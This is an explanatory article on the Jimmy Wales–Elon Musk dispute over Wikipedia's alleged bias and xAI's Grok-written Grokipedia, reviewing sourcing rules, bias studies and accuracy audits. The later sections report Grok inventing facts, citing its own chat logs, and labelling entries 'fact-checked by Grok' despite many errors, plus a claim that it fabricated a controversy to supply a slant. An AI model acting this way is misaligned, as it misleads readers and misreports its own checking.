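# Jimmy Wales and Elon Musk on Wikipedia's Bias and Grokipedia

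## How the dispute began and how the two encyclopedias are made

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Jimmy Wales, an internet entrepreneur, founded it with Larry Sanger in January 2001 and still sits on the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site. Elon Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. Since 2022 he has argued that Wikipedia leans left. On 27 October 2025 his AI company xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026, and now trading as SpaceXAI) launched a competitor, Grokipedia.

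Grok, xAI's large language model, writes Grokipedia. Such a model is trained on vast amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. It can produce hallucinations, which are false statements that it makes up and presents as fact. Wales rejects the charge that Wikipedia is biased. He also doubts that a language model can write an accurate encyclopedia, and thinks nobody can trust one whose workings are hidden.

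### How volunteers make a Wikipedia article

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, without credentials. Almost a million people do so each year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). They maintain more than seven million articles in English and about 65 million across all languages. Will Dunn's New Statesman profile *Jimmy Wales* (October 2025) traces Wales's faith in this method to an essay he read as a student, "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that knowledge is scattered among many people, so no central authority can know more than all of them together, each acting on what they know.

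The main rule for these volunteers is the neutral point of view. An article must set out the significant views that reliable sources have published on its subject, fairly, in proportion and "as far as possible, without editorial bias", as quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Wikipedia not run by ‘left-wing activists’, says founder after Elon Musk criticism* (2025). A view that few reliable sources take seriously therefore gets little space. Molly White's *Elon Musk and the right’s war on Wikipedia* gives the example of the climate change article, which includes sceptical positions but draws them mainly from scientific publications and other reliable coverage.

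Much therefore depends on which sources count as reliable. Editors decide this through public debate and keep a list of past decisions on frequently discussed publications. The ratings range from "generally reliable" through "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should generally not cite the publication. White, who has edited Wikipedia for more than 18 years, insists that the list does not ban sources. Editors still judge case by case, and they can sometimes cite even a deprecated newspaper to support a particular statement.

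The best-known deprecated source is the Daily Mail, a right-wing British newspaper. Editors deprecated it in 2017 over uncorrected false stories, invented quotations and manipulated images, and they have discussed the paper more than fifty times. Dunn objected to Wales that the Mail has a regulator, named journalists and legal responsibility for its stories, while Wikipedia does not. Wales answered that the paper was "full of misinformation on a daily basis" and gave the example of a 2014 story that Beijing was showing the sunrise on giant screens because of the smog. He looked into the story and found that the paper had misread a viral picture of an advertising billboard. The story was still online more than a decade later.

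Political leaning alone does not decide these ratings. The Wall Street Journal and the Telegraph, both on the right, are rated generally reliable, while the left-wing Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats are rated unreliable. But White acknowledges that more of the outlets rated unreliable are far to the right than far to the left. White's explanation is that those outlets publish falsehoods more often, though a critic could blame bias among Wikipedia's editors. Much of what Musk has said about Wikipedia concerns this disagreement.

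Each article also has a public history, which records every change and lets editors reverse it, and a talk page, where editors argue over the content. An episode from 2024 gives an idea of how this works. On 22 July an editor cut several passages from Wikipedia's very long biography of Bill Clinton, among them one on his connections to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. One minute later the material went into two separate articles on parts of Clinton's life. Three weeks after that, a different editor put the Epstein passage back into the main biography. An online commentator took the cut for a cover-up and made a video about it, and on 31 December Musk reposted the video, telling his followers to give nothing to Wikipedia "until they start being truthful". White could reconstruct the whole sequence from the public history. (Openness does not prevent manipulation, as White admits. Paid editors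 and coordinated groups have slanted articles, sometimes for a good while, particularly on subjects that few people watch.)

Donations fund the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia without advertising. The foundation spends between $150 million and $200 million a year, about half of it on infrastructure, and does not pay the people who write the articles. Because it relies on donations, an obvious way for a critic to put pressure on it is to appeal to its donors, as Musk has done several times.

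### Musk's turn against Wikipedia

Musk used to like the site. "I love Wikipedia. Just gets better over time," he posted in March 2017, and on its twentieth birthday, 15 January 2021, he wrote, "So glad you exist." But White found an old post showing that Musk had already complained in December 2019 that his biography described him as an early investor in Tesla rather than a founder. By the end of 2021 he was saying that his "enemies" had written the page.

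The broader charge dates from the summer of 2022. On 28 July the right-wing commentator Mike Cernovich posted that Wikipedia had changed its definition of a recession to help the Biden administration. This was false. The article had for years given the popular definition, two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, and still did. The next day Musk wrote that Wikipedia was "losing its objectivity" and tagged Wales. Wales pointed him to an editors' note on the article's talk page and added, "Reading too much Twitter nonsense is making you stupid." He told Musk to call the following week if he wanted "a real discussion".

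In December 2022 somebody proposed deleting the Wikipedia article on the Twitter Files, a set of internal company documents that Musk had released to journalists. Musk took this as a sign of "a non-trivial left-wing bias". Any user can make such a proposal, and the editors closed this one early, with an overwhelming consensus to keep it.

Musk then asked, in October 2023, why the Wikimedia Foundation needed so much money when a copy of Wikipedia's entire text would fit on a phone. That same year, he offered $1 billion if Wikipedia would change its name to "Dickipedia". Fortune (2023) reported that Wales responded in November by attacking what X had become under Musk's ownership.

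On 24 December 2024, Musk called for a boycott: "Stop donating to Wokepedia until they restore balance to their editing authority." He was endorsing a post by Chaya Raichik, who runs the account Libs of TikTok and had read a chart of the foundation's budget as showing $50 million for "diversity, equity, and inclusion". White replies that the money went to work such as recruiting editors for neglected subjects, countering disinformation and improving the reliability of sources.

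White thinks Musk had a personal grievance before he had a principled objection. The dates fit, since Musk complained about his own page more than two years before he complained about Wikipedia's objectivity. But White is a long-serving Wikipedia editor arguing a case, and Musk could be right about bias even if he began with a grudge.

Musk took a milder tone in private. "He's very pleasant to me," Wales told Dunn. The day after the November 2024 presidential election, Musk messaged Wales to ask for a correction to a Wikipedia page that described a friend of his as "far right". Wales looked at the page and decided that the friend was "definitely not far right, or even right wing", but other editors had already corrected it by then. Wales has not named the friend, so outsiders cannot check the story. Both men could cite Wales's account, Musk because Wikipedia carried the kind of wrong political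 label he objects to, and Wales because volunteers removed it without his help.

### The entry on the inauguration gesture

On 20 January 2025, Musk spoke at an event for Donald Trump's second inauguration. He thanked the crowd, put his right hand to the left side of his chest and then flung the arm out, palm open. He turned to the people behind him and repeated the movement. Wikipedia editors added the episode to his biography and to the article on the Nazi salute.

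On the Tuesday Musk reposted what appeared to be a passage from the entry. AFP's *Musk, Wikipedia founder in row over how to describe 'Nazi salute'* (2025) gives its text, and notes that the wording on the site was slightly different a day later. The passage made three statements. Musk had twice extended his right arm towards the crowd at an upward angle; the gesture had drawn comparisons to a Nazi or fascist salute; and Musk had denied that it meant anything. (Dunn puts the entry in the month of the election, which cannot be right. CJR's *The Right Takes Aim at Wikipedia* (2025) agrees with AFP in placing the quarrel in the week of the inauguration.)

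Musk objected to Wikipedia's sources. He wrote that because its editors accept "legacy media propaganda" as valid, the encyclopedia "naturally simply becomes an extension of legacy media propaganda". He then demanded, in words Lila Shroff (2025) quotes in The Atlantic, "Defund Wikipedia until balance is restored!"

Wales replied on X, asking Musk whether there was "anything you consider inaccurate in that description?" He said it was true that Musk had made the gesture twice, that many people had compared it to a Nazi salute, and that Musk had denied it had any meaning. "That's fact," Wales wrote. "Every element of it." He also remarked that Musk was "unhappy that Wikipedia is not for sale", a dig at Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022. The call to defund the site seems to have backfired, at least by Wales's account. "We made a ton of money that day," he told Dunn, without giving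 a figure.

Wales has the stronger case on the passage's accuracy, since Musk's post did not identify any false statements. But Wales's reply does not fully answer the complaint. Musk was objecting to who gets to supply the facts, and an article can be slanted by what its editors chose to include even if every sentence is true. Wikipedia's own rule requires proportion as well as accuracy for this reason. Wales grants that the volunteers have biases, and he told BBC Science Focus that his remedy is "to get more people involved", including thoughtful conservatives.

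In April 2025 Edward Martin, then the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, also put pressure on Wikipedia. In a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, he accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda to Americans. He implicitly threatened the foundation's non-profit status, and with it the tax exemptions that the foundation and its donors receive.

### How Grokipedia came about and how Grok writes it

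The idea for Grokipedia came up in September 2025 at the All-In podcast's conference, where Musk was on stage with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, talking about how Grok was working through Wikipedia and other sources. Sacks complained that "Wikipedia is so biased, it's a constant war", and suggested that Musk publish the result as Grokipedia. On 30 September Musk announced that xAI was building it and promised "a massive improvement over Wikipedia". Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reproduces the post in which he called the project a necessary step towards "understanding the Universe".

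Musk had planned to launch Grokipedia on 20 October but put it off for a week, he said, "to purge out the propaganda". The site went online on 27 October as version 0.1, crashed, and came back. By the next day it held 885,279 articles, according to Nino Paoli (2025) in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*. Musk promised version 1.0 would be ten times better, but thought version 0.1 was already better than Wikipedia.

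At the conference Musk had said, roughly, that Grok takes a source such as a Wikipedia page and works out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing". It then writes a new version that removes the false statements, corrects the half-true ones and adds the missing context. This was a remark on stage, not a technical specification, but it shows a deep difference between the two encyclopedias. Wikipedia editors are supposed to ask what reliable sources have published about a matter, and in what proportion, whereas Grok, as Musk described it, has to determine whether each statement is true.

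Readers soon noticed how much of the new site was Wikipedia's own text. Michigan Public (2025) gave the example of Grokipedia's page on buttocks, which was virtually a copy of Wikipedia's without the pictures. On 31 October Musk said the copying was intentional, because the team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top one million articles and change them. Some pages stayed nearly word for word the same, while Grok wrote others from scratch. *What did Elon change?* (2025) used a random sample and found that the rewriting was heaviest in Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, and especially in biographies and articles on politics, society and history.

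People cannot edit Grokipedia directly. Logged-in readers who spot a mistake can suggest an edit through a form, and Grok either rejects it or approves it and makes the change. Grok can also suggest edits itself.

Copying Wikipedia is legal under its Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone copy, change and even sell the text if they credit the source and release their own version on the same terms. People had forked Wikipedia, meaning they copied it and developed the copy independently, many times before Musk did. Grokipedia's copied pages end with a notice that xAI adapted the content from Wikipedia. The remaining pages carry xAI's own X Community License, which permits non-commercial and research use but requires commercial use to follow the company's acceptable-use policy. Wikipedia's licence does not allow such restrictions on reuse, so Wikipedia cannot easily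 copy text from those pages. It is less clear how much of a Wikipedia article Grok must rewrite before the result stops being an adaptation and xAI may put it under its own licence.

Grokipedia has since gone through two more versions and grown about sevenfold:

- **21 November 2025:** xAI released version 0.2, in which Grok reviews suggested edits and carries out the ones it approves. In the same month Musk said that he would rename the site Encyclopedia Galactica once it was "good enough", and that it had a "long way to go".
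- **August 2026:** The site's landing page gave a total of over six million articles, as DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, reported during a halt in updates that lasted from late April until September.
- **30 September 2026:** xAI released version 0.3, with a new logo and redesigned pages, shortly after edits had resumed, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site.

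## Which encyclopedia is more biased?

### The case against Wikipedia

Musk's complaint about "legacy media propaganda" makes most sense as a claim about sources. If the newspapers and broadcasters that Wikipedia's editors accept as reliable lean left, an honest, careful editor who follows every rule will still write a left-leaning article.

Others blame the editors more. Shortly before Dunn interviewed Wales in October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Wikipedia was "hopelessly biased" and that "an army of left-wing activists" controlled it. He also complained that AI models treat it as a trusted source, which would pass any slant on to chatbot users.

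Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, makes a slightly different charge. According to *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), he thinks Wikipedia has abandoned its neutrality policy and now favours a left-leaning, liberal or "establishment" perspective, so he no longer regards it as reliable. A left-wing dissident could object to an "establishment" bias as much as Musk does, because an encyclopedia that defers to universities, government agencies and large newspapers will lean towards whatever those institutions believe at the time.

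Some research supports these complaints. Rozado cites work on how Wikipedia settles disputes between editors, which found that rulings on sources and enforcement of rules favoured left-of-centre viewpoints. In 2012 the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched more than 20,000 articles on American politics for phrases that Democrats in Congress preferred, such as "estate tax", and for Republican ones, such as "death tax". The Democratic phrases were more common, and a 2018 repeat of the study gave similar results.

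But Greenstein and Zhu also found that Wikipedia's average slant was shrinking. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, this was mostly because newer articles, which were less slanted or leaned Republican, came to outnumber the older ones. Revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly, which gives some reason to doubt Wales's remedy for bias, which is to have more people come and fix the articles.

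### The Manhattan Institute study

Rozado's own report is the most cited recent evidence for a left-wing slant. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published it in June 2024. Rozado chose 1,628 terms with political connotations, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and media organisations. For each term, he randomly selected up to 200 paragraphs that used it from an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. He then used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify each use as positive, neutral or negative, and averaged the 175,205 results by term on a scale from 1 to −1.

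He found a "mild to moderate" tendency for Wikipedia to write more negatively about public figures on the right than about those on the left. This held for recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, state governors, Western prime ministers, and American journalists and news organisations, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks. Wikipedia also associated names on the right more often with anger and disgust, and names on the left more often with joy.

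Rozado took most of his lists of names from existing sources and got similar results with a second sample of paragraphs, so the gap is probably not due to which names and paragraphs he chose. The reason for the gap is less clear. In his published data, the model rated a sentence as negative towards the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, though the sentence only reported that a Connecticut trade union had clashed with it. If politicians on the right had been through more quarrels or scandals in these years, a fair encyclopedia would show a gap too. Rozado considers a narrower objection, that conservatives may express more negative emotion. He replies that he told the model to rate how the text treats a person, not what the person says, but this doesn't address the effect of quarrels and scandals.

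Bayer (2024), in a review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, raises further doubts. (The review appeared in the Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write, so it isn't disinterested either.) Rozado apparently never checked the model's judgements against those of human raters. Eight of his ten groups of people and organisations are American, so he mostly measures an international encyclopedia by the political divisions of one country. Wales made a similar point in 2006, when he guessed that Wikipedia's editors were "slightly more liberal" than the US population because English speakers worldwide are. The results for prime ministers are also odd. Tony Abbott had the lowest average and Scott Morrison tied for the highest, though both led Australia's main conservative party.

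Bayer also questions Rozado's assumption that an unbiased encyclopedia would be equally warm towards both sides. Wikipedia's rule is to reflect reliable sources in proportion. Its list of winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, is 97% male because the winners are. By the same reasoning, if reliable sources are harder on the right, Wikipedia should be too.

That is a good defence of the editors, but it doesn't answer Musk's complaint that the sources are slanted and Wikipedia copies them faithfully. One would expect a sentiment gap if he were right, but also if the press were reporting accurately on a period in which the right behaved worse. Rozado's numbers don't show which explanation is correct.

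### Wales's answer and what he concedes

In BBC Science Focus' interview *Elon Musk? AI? ‘Crazy left-wing activists’?*, Wales called the "Wokepedia" label "factually wrong" and gave the entry on "woman" as his example. The entry begins with the definition "adult female human" and discusses the more complicated questions about gender further down. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that activists have captured the whole site, but it is weak evidence about Wikipedia's overall bias because it is one uncontroversial sentence from more than seven million articles.

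At a CNBC event the day after Grokipedia's launch, Wales was "completely unapologetic" about relying on mainstream sources, Rosenbaum reports in *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales isn’t worried about Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. "We don't treat random crackpots the same as The New England Journal of Medicine," he said, and this "doesn't make us woke". Dunn pointed out to him that Wikipedia may mention the Daily Mail but doesn't link to it, even in articles about stories that the paper broke. Wales replied that editors who can choose between the Mail and The New England Journal of Medicine will not take the Mail.

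Wales is clearly right about medicine. But medical journals can settle few of the disputes Musk cares about. Editors have to choose among newspapers when they decide whether a politician counts as "far right" or how much space a scandal deserves, and that choice is much closer to a political one. Wales's best evidence here is that editors accept some right-wing papers, such as the Telegraph, which suggests they are judging accuracy at least some of the time.

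But Wales told BBC Science Focus that he sometimes reads a Wikipedia article and thinks it "isn't really fair to both sides". He thinks the editors were writing from the sources they knew and may never have come across the other side of the debate, so somebody needs to bring it to them. "We shouldn't be 'wokepedia,'" he said at the CNBC event, adding that Wikipedia has to take complaints of bias seriously. According to the podcast site Spoken Goods' summary of one of his interviews, he worries that Musk's attacks will put off the thoughtful conservatives he wants as editors and attract ideologues instead.

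Wales soon found a serious case himself. On 2 November 2025 he wrote on the talk page of the article "Gaza genocide" that it was a "particularly egregious" failure of neutrality. The article opened by defining its subject as Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people", according to Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025). Wales objected that the article made this "highly contested" claim without attributing it to anyone, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). Another editor had already locked the page on 28 October. *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page* mentions that some editors had complained of an edit war, in which people keep undoing each other's changes.

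Wales told the editors that neutrality was "non-negotiable" and that their consensus could not override it, as quoted in Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*. This is in tension with his faith in the crowd. The article had plenty of sources, and an editor who believed most of the reliable ones supported the word "genocide" could appeal to the same neutrality rule Wales cited. Some critics thought Wales was the biased one. In a letter that December, the Muslim civil rights group CAIR (2025) argued that he was unfit to comment because he had called himself "a strong supporter of Israel" and had accepted a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University.

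Musk's side can fairly cite this episode, because Wikipedia's own founder thought its editors had stated a disputed political charge as fact on a subject many people were reading about.

### What Grok kept and what it cites

*What did Elon change?*, by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, gives the most detailed picture of Grokipedia at its launch. Between 28 and 30 October 2025, they downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They cut each article into short overlapping chunks, turned each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means two chunks matched completely.

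Fifty-six percent of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, and some copied Wikipedia word for word. The entry on an Indian power station kept the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial were less similar, at 0.73, and 93% of them lacked the notice. So Grok was much more likely to rewrite an article if its subject was controversial.

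The two encyclopedias share 57 of their 100 most-cited websites, among them the New York Times, the Guardian and the BBC. Grokipedia's top 100 has fewer mainstream news outlets (29 against 40) and more academic sites (19 against 2). It also relies more on government sites and on social media. To judge quality, Triedman and Mantzarlis used both the ratings of Wikipedia's editors and an outside set of scores that combines several expert ratings of news sites:

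| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally reliable" on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| "Generally unreliable" on Wikipedia's list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| "Blacklisted" on Wikipedia's list | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Outside score of 0.6 or more out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Musk would reject the first three rows, since Wikipedia's list is exactly what he objects to. The outside scores matter for that reason, and they point the same way. Some cases hardly depend on anyone's list. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers in a corpus of this size, and neither set of ratings covers most of the websites that the two encyclopedias cite. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a connection that the paper discloses while describing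 the research as independent.)

The study found that Grok also cited itself, with 1,050 links to conversations between X users and the chatbot. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one that begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of the dirt was solid and some speculative.

The finding about academic sources needs a correction. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited articles in September 2026, using a language model to classify nearly 600,000 citations one by one. The academic share of Wikipedia's citations was about 2.7 times that of Grokipedia's. This result probably differs from the earlier finding partly because Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, which a count of websites doesn't register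 as academic. The samples and dates also differ. Grokipedia relied 2.7 times as much as Wikipedia on think tanks and advocacy groups, and 4.9 times as much on user-generated content. News made up 31% of Grokipedia's citations and 44% of Wikipedia's.

Grok has therefore reduced the role of the "legacy media", as Musk wanted. It relies more on official documents, company publications, advocacy and social media posts, and it is hard to see why this mixture would be more neutral.

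### Which way Grokipedia leans

Some of the rewritten entries have an obvious slant. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States began with the history of the American press, while Grokipedia's defined the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major news outlets. Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, included criticism of his record on child sexual exploitation as chief prosecutor, an accusation Musk had also made. Triedman and Mantzarlis offer these as anecdotes and say their sample is too small to prove a pattern.

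Reporters found other examples of slant in Grokipedia. In November 2025, NBC News noted that its article on Adolf Hitler did not mention the Holocaust until about 13,000 words in, while Wikipedia's mentioned it in the first paragraph. Grokipedia's entry on Musk left out his inauguration gesture. Neither problem would show up in a count of sources, because the slant lies in the order of the material and in what is left out.

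Larger studies find a smaller and less consistent shift. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026, compared 17,790 pairs of articles from among Wikipedia's most-edited pages. Grok had extensively rewritten the article in 66% of the pairs, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Overall, both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning news outlets to a similar degree. Grokipedia's sources shifted to the right mainly in articles on religion, history, literature and art. An outlet's political lean is only an indirect measure of an article's bias, since an article can cite the Guardian to attack it.

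*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of the two encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. It used a classifier trained on newspaper articles to score every sentence from left to right. Most articles on both sites scored left of centre, and Grokipedia's scored further right than Wikipedia's on all six subjects. Six pairs of articles is a very small sample, and the classifier seems crude. It scored as left-leaning a Wikipedia sentence reporting a study in which waiting periods for gun purchases reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%, a finding that a neutral article might well include.

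Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, took 395 widely read pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories and mapped who supports or opposes whom in each encyclopedia's version. The two versions were nearly the same for more than three quarters of the people and organisations. The differences showed up in the opening sections. The paper's introduction describes Grokipedia's language as more "moralized" and more focused on conflict, but in the detailed results for US politics, Grokipedia had more praise and less controversy than Wikipedia for the Republicans Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth.

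### Rating both by the same standard

Rozado's sentiment gap and the Gaza article give some support to Musk's claims about Wikipedia, but they aren't evidence that Grokipedia is neutral. Likewise, Wikipedia might still lean left even if Grokipedia cited Stormfront a thousand times. Grokipedia being further right than Wikipedia doesn't show which is more biased, because if Wikipedia leans left, a move to the right could bring an article closer to neutral. Determining which is more biased requires measuring how far each one is from neutral.

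*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". To determine which politicians were right-wing, the researchers used experts' existing classifications of their parties rather than the models' judgments.

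The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings, which placed Grokipedia's articles an average of 0.42 points from neutral and Wikipedia's an average of 0.38.

Both encyclopedias also treated politicians differently depending on their party's ideology. Grokipedia described politicians from economically right-wing parties more favourably and those from parties that support LGBT equality less favourably. Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration, and showed no significant lean on economics. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, against 6% in Wikipedia's. These results are consistent with the "mild to moderate" slant Rozado found in Wikipedia, and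 suggest that Grokipedia has a stronger slant of its own.

Musk has a reasonable objection to this test. The judges worked from a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. But language models also learn from Wikipedia, and Rozado found that some of its political associations turn up in OpenAI's models. The judges may therefore have learned what a neutral article looks like from Wikipedia itself. They also varied widely in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%.

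The articles date from March 2026, before version 0.3, so Grokipedia may have changed since. Still, this is the most direct comparison of the two, and it goes against Musk. A better test would have people from the left and the right rate the same pairs without knowing which site each text came from. Vlahos and colleagues did not use human raters but propose adding them in future work.

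## Can a language model write an accurate encyclopedia?

On 28 October 2025, the day after Grokipedia went online, Musk posted that it "will exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". The same day, Wales told the CNBC event in New York that "the LLMs he is using to write it are going to make massive errors". He also said, as Rosenbaum reports, that he hadn't "had the time to really look at Grokipedia", so he was predicting from what he knew of language models in general.

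Musk set no date, so his forecast could still come true. But even two orders of magnitude would be a hundredfold improvement. In August 2026, Grokipedia still had fewer articles than the English Wikipedia. To be a hundred times as accurate, it would have to make only one mistake for every hundred in Wikipedia.

### Wales's argument about hallucination

Wales made his case most fully in an August 2026 interview by Ioanna Thoma, *Jimmy Wales: ‘AI can generate answers. It still can’t earn trust’*, which Fortune republished. He points out that a language model writes whatever seems most likely to come next. The result usually sounds coherent, but he thinks this doesn't mean the model understands the facts.

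Wales argues that errors become more common as the topic becomes more obscure. A chatbot will probably answer a question about Taylor Swift accurately but may invent an answer about somebody less known. He often tests new chatbots by asking who his wife is. She worked in British politics and is "not famous but known", and he says the answer is always "plausible but wrong".

Finally, plausible errors get past readers. Nobody would believe that Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars, but many people would miss a wrong name for one of her relatives or an album that doesn't exist. Wales gives an example from the German Wikipedia, where a volunteer wrote a program to check the ISBNs (book identification numbers) in citations. Some of the bad numbers looked like typing errors, but editors then realised that the books did not exist. They traced the citations to one newcomer, who had asked ChatGPT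 for references without knowing that it could make them up.

These are good examples of what happens when a chatbot answers from memory. But Grok had Wikipedia's articles to work from and could search the web, and a model that has found a page naming Wales's wife doesn't need to guess. His argument is therefore strongest for subjects on which good sources are scarce. (A model with good sources can still misread them, of course, or mix up two people with the same name.)

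Wales has held to his view while the models have improved. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he called Grokipedia "a cartoon imitation of an encyclopedia" and praised Wikipedia's "obsessives", the volunteers who know a niche subject well enough to catch mistakes. Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a ‘Cartoon Imitation’ of Wikipedia* supported him by citing a hallucination rate of 79%, but that was the worst result in a set of 2025 tests on older models. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June Wales told AFP that newer models hallucinate less, though the problem remained "very, very bad". In August he told Thoma that AI would probably support more of the editing process, but that the error rate was "still too high" for final authorship.

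Wales predicted that Grokipedia would have many errors, and he said outright that the models of 2025 were not good enough to write an encyclopedia. He has not made the further claim that no language model ever could be, and his use of words like "still" leaves room for a better one. His point about next-word prediction seems to lead towards that claim, though, since it would apply to future language models too.

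### What people found when they checked Grokipedia

In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, Tuquero (2025) reviewed a selection of entries for the fact-checking site PolitiFact two weeks after the launch. Much of the text came from Wikipedia. The problems were in Grok's additions, which lacked citations, cited sources that didn't support them, or were misleading or opinionated. For instance, the entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia and added that her father had died in May 2021, citing a Vice ranking of Canadian indie rock songs published in 2017, when he was still alive.

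The statement about 2021 in the Feist example could still be true, even though an article from 2017 can't support it. Tuquero's review wrongly faulted Grokipedia for writing that the physics prize is traditionally the first presented at the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact withdrew the point three weeks later.

Several people have checked entries on themselves. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger describes checking his within days of the launch and gives it a "C". Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong emphasis or a plausible but mistaken inference, but some were worse. Grok invented the claim that his family was only nominally religious, and implied that his father's work as a seabird biologist made him an agnostic. It also suggested that Sanger opposed open editing on Wikipedia, though he had championed it. He blames that error on bad journalism, which Grok repeated because it couldn't detect the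 mistake.

Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, writes in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026) that the basic facts in his Grokipedia biography were accurate. But the entry also described a controversy over his reporting that never took place. He thinks Grok produced this false claim because it was pushed to supply a conservative viewpoint. If he is right, the model's instructions caused the error, and better recall of facts would not have prevented it.

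Grokipedia did better on one obscure subject than Wales's argument would suggest. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), a blog post by a specialist in the modern revival of that form, found the entry surprisingly accurate and free of outright hallucinations, though "dangerously almost accurate". Grok had frequently cited the specialist's own work. A language model may therefore be able to handle an obscure subject if somebody has written about it carefully and the model can find the text.

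The most detailed audit came a year after the launch. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, recounts finding two entries about himself. One, which had more mistakes than he could count, merged him with Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. According to this entry, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then went into journalism and won a Pulitzer Prize.

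The other entry really was about Adair, and he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Only seven were hallucinations, such as an award from Manhattan College. This matters for Wales's argument because it suggests that hallucination was not the entry's main problem. The entry had one error for every 175 words. At that rate, Adair's 700-word Wikipedia biography would have four errors, but he found none. Both Grokipedia entries carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

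Yet Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. His Wikipedia biography dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and has no criticism of his work. He found that Grok is good at finding details in little-visited parts of the internet, and can add context and balance that a Wikipedia article lacks. At the launch, Sanger also thought Grokipedia's articles were often richer in relevant detail, because Grok could draw on many more kinds of source than Wikipedia's editors allow. Both men complained that their Grokipedia entries were padded. Sanger's summarised his dissertation three times, and Adair's explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

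Three biographies are a tiny sample, and people are more likely to write about an entry if it is bad. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) made a much larger comparison. They had a language model write articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects from memory, without web access. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten factual claims from each article and from Grokipedia's article on the same subject. It then checked each claim against Wikipedia and a selection of other reference sites, and classified it as supported, contradicted or left open by that evidence.

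Grokipedia did worse than the model writing from memory. Its share of supported claims was 6.9 percentage points lower, and its share of contradicted claims was more than twice as high. The comparison covered heavily edited subjects, where Wales would expect a model to make the fewest mistakes.

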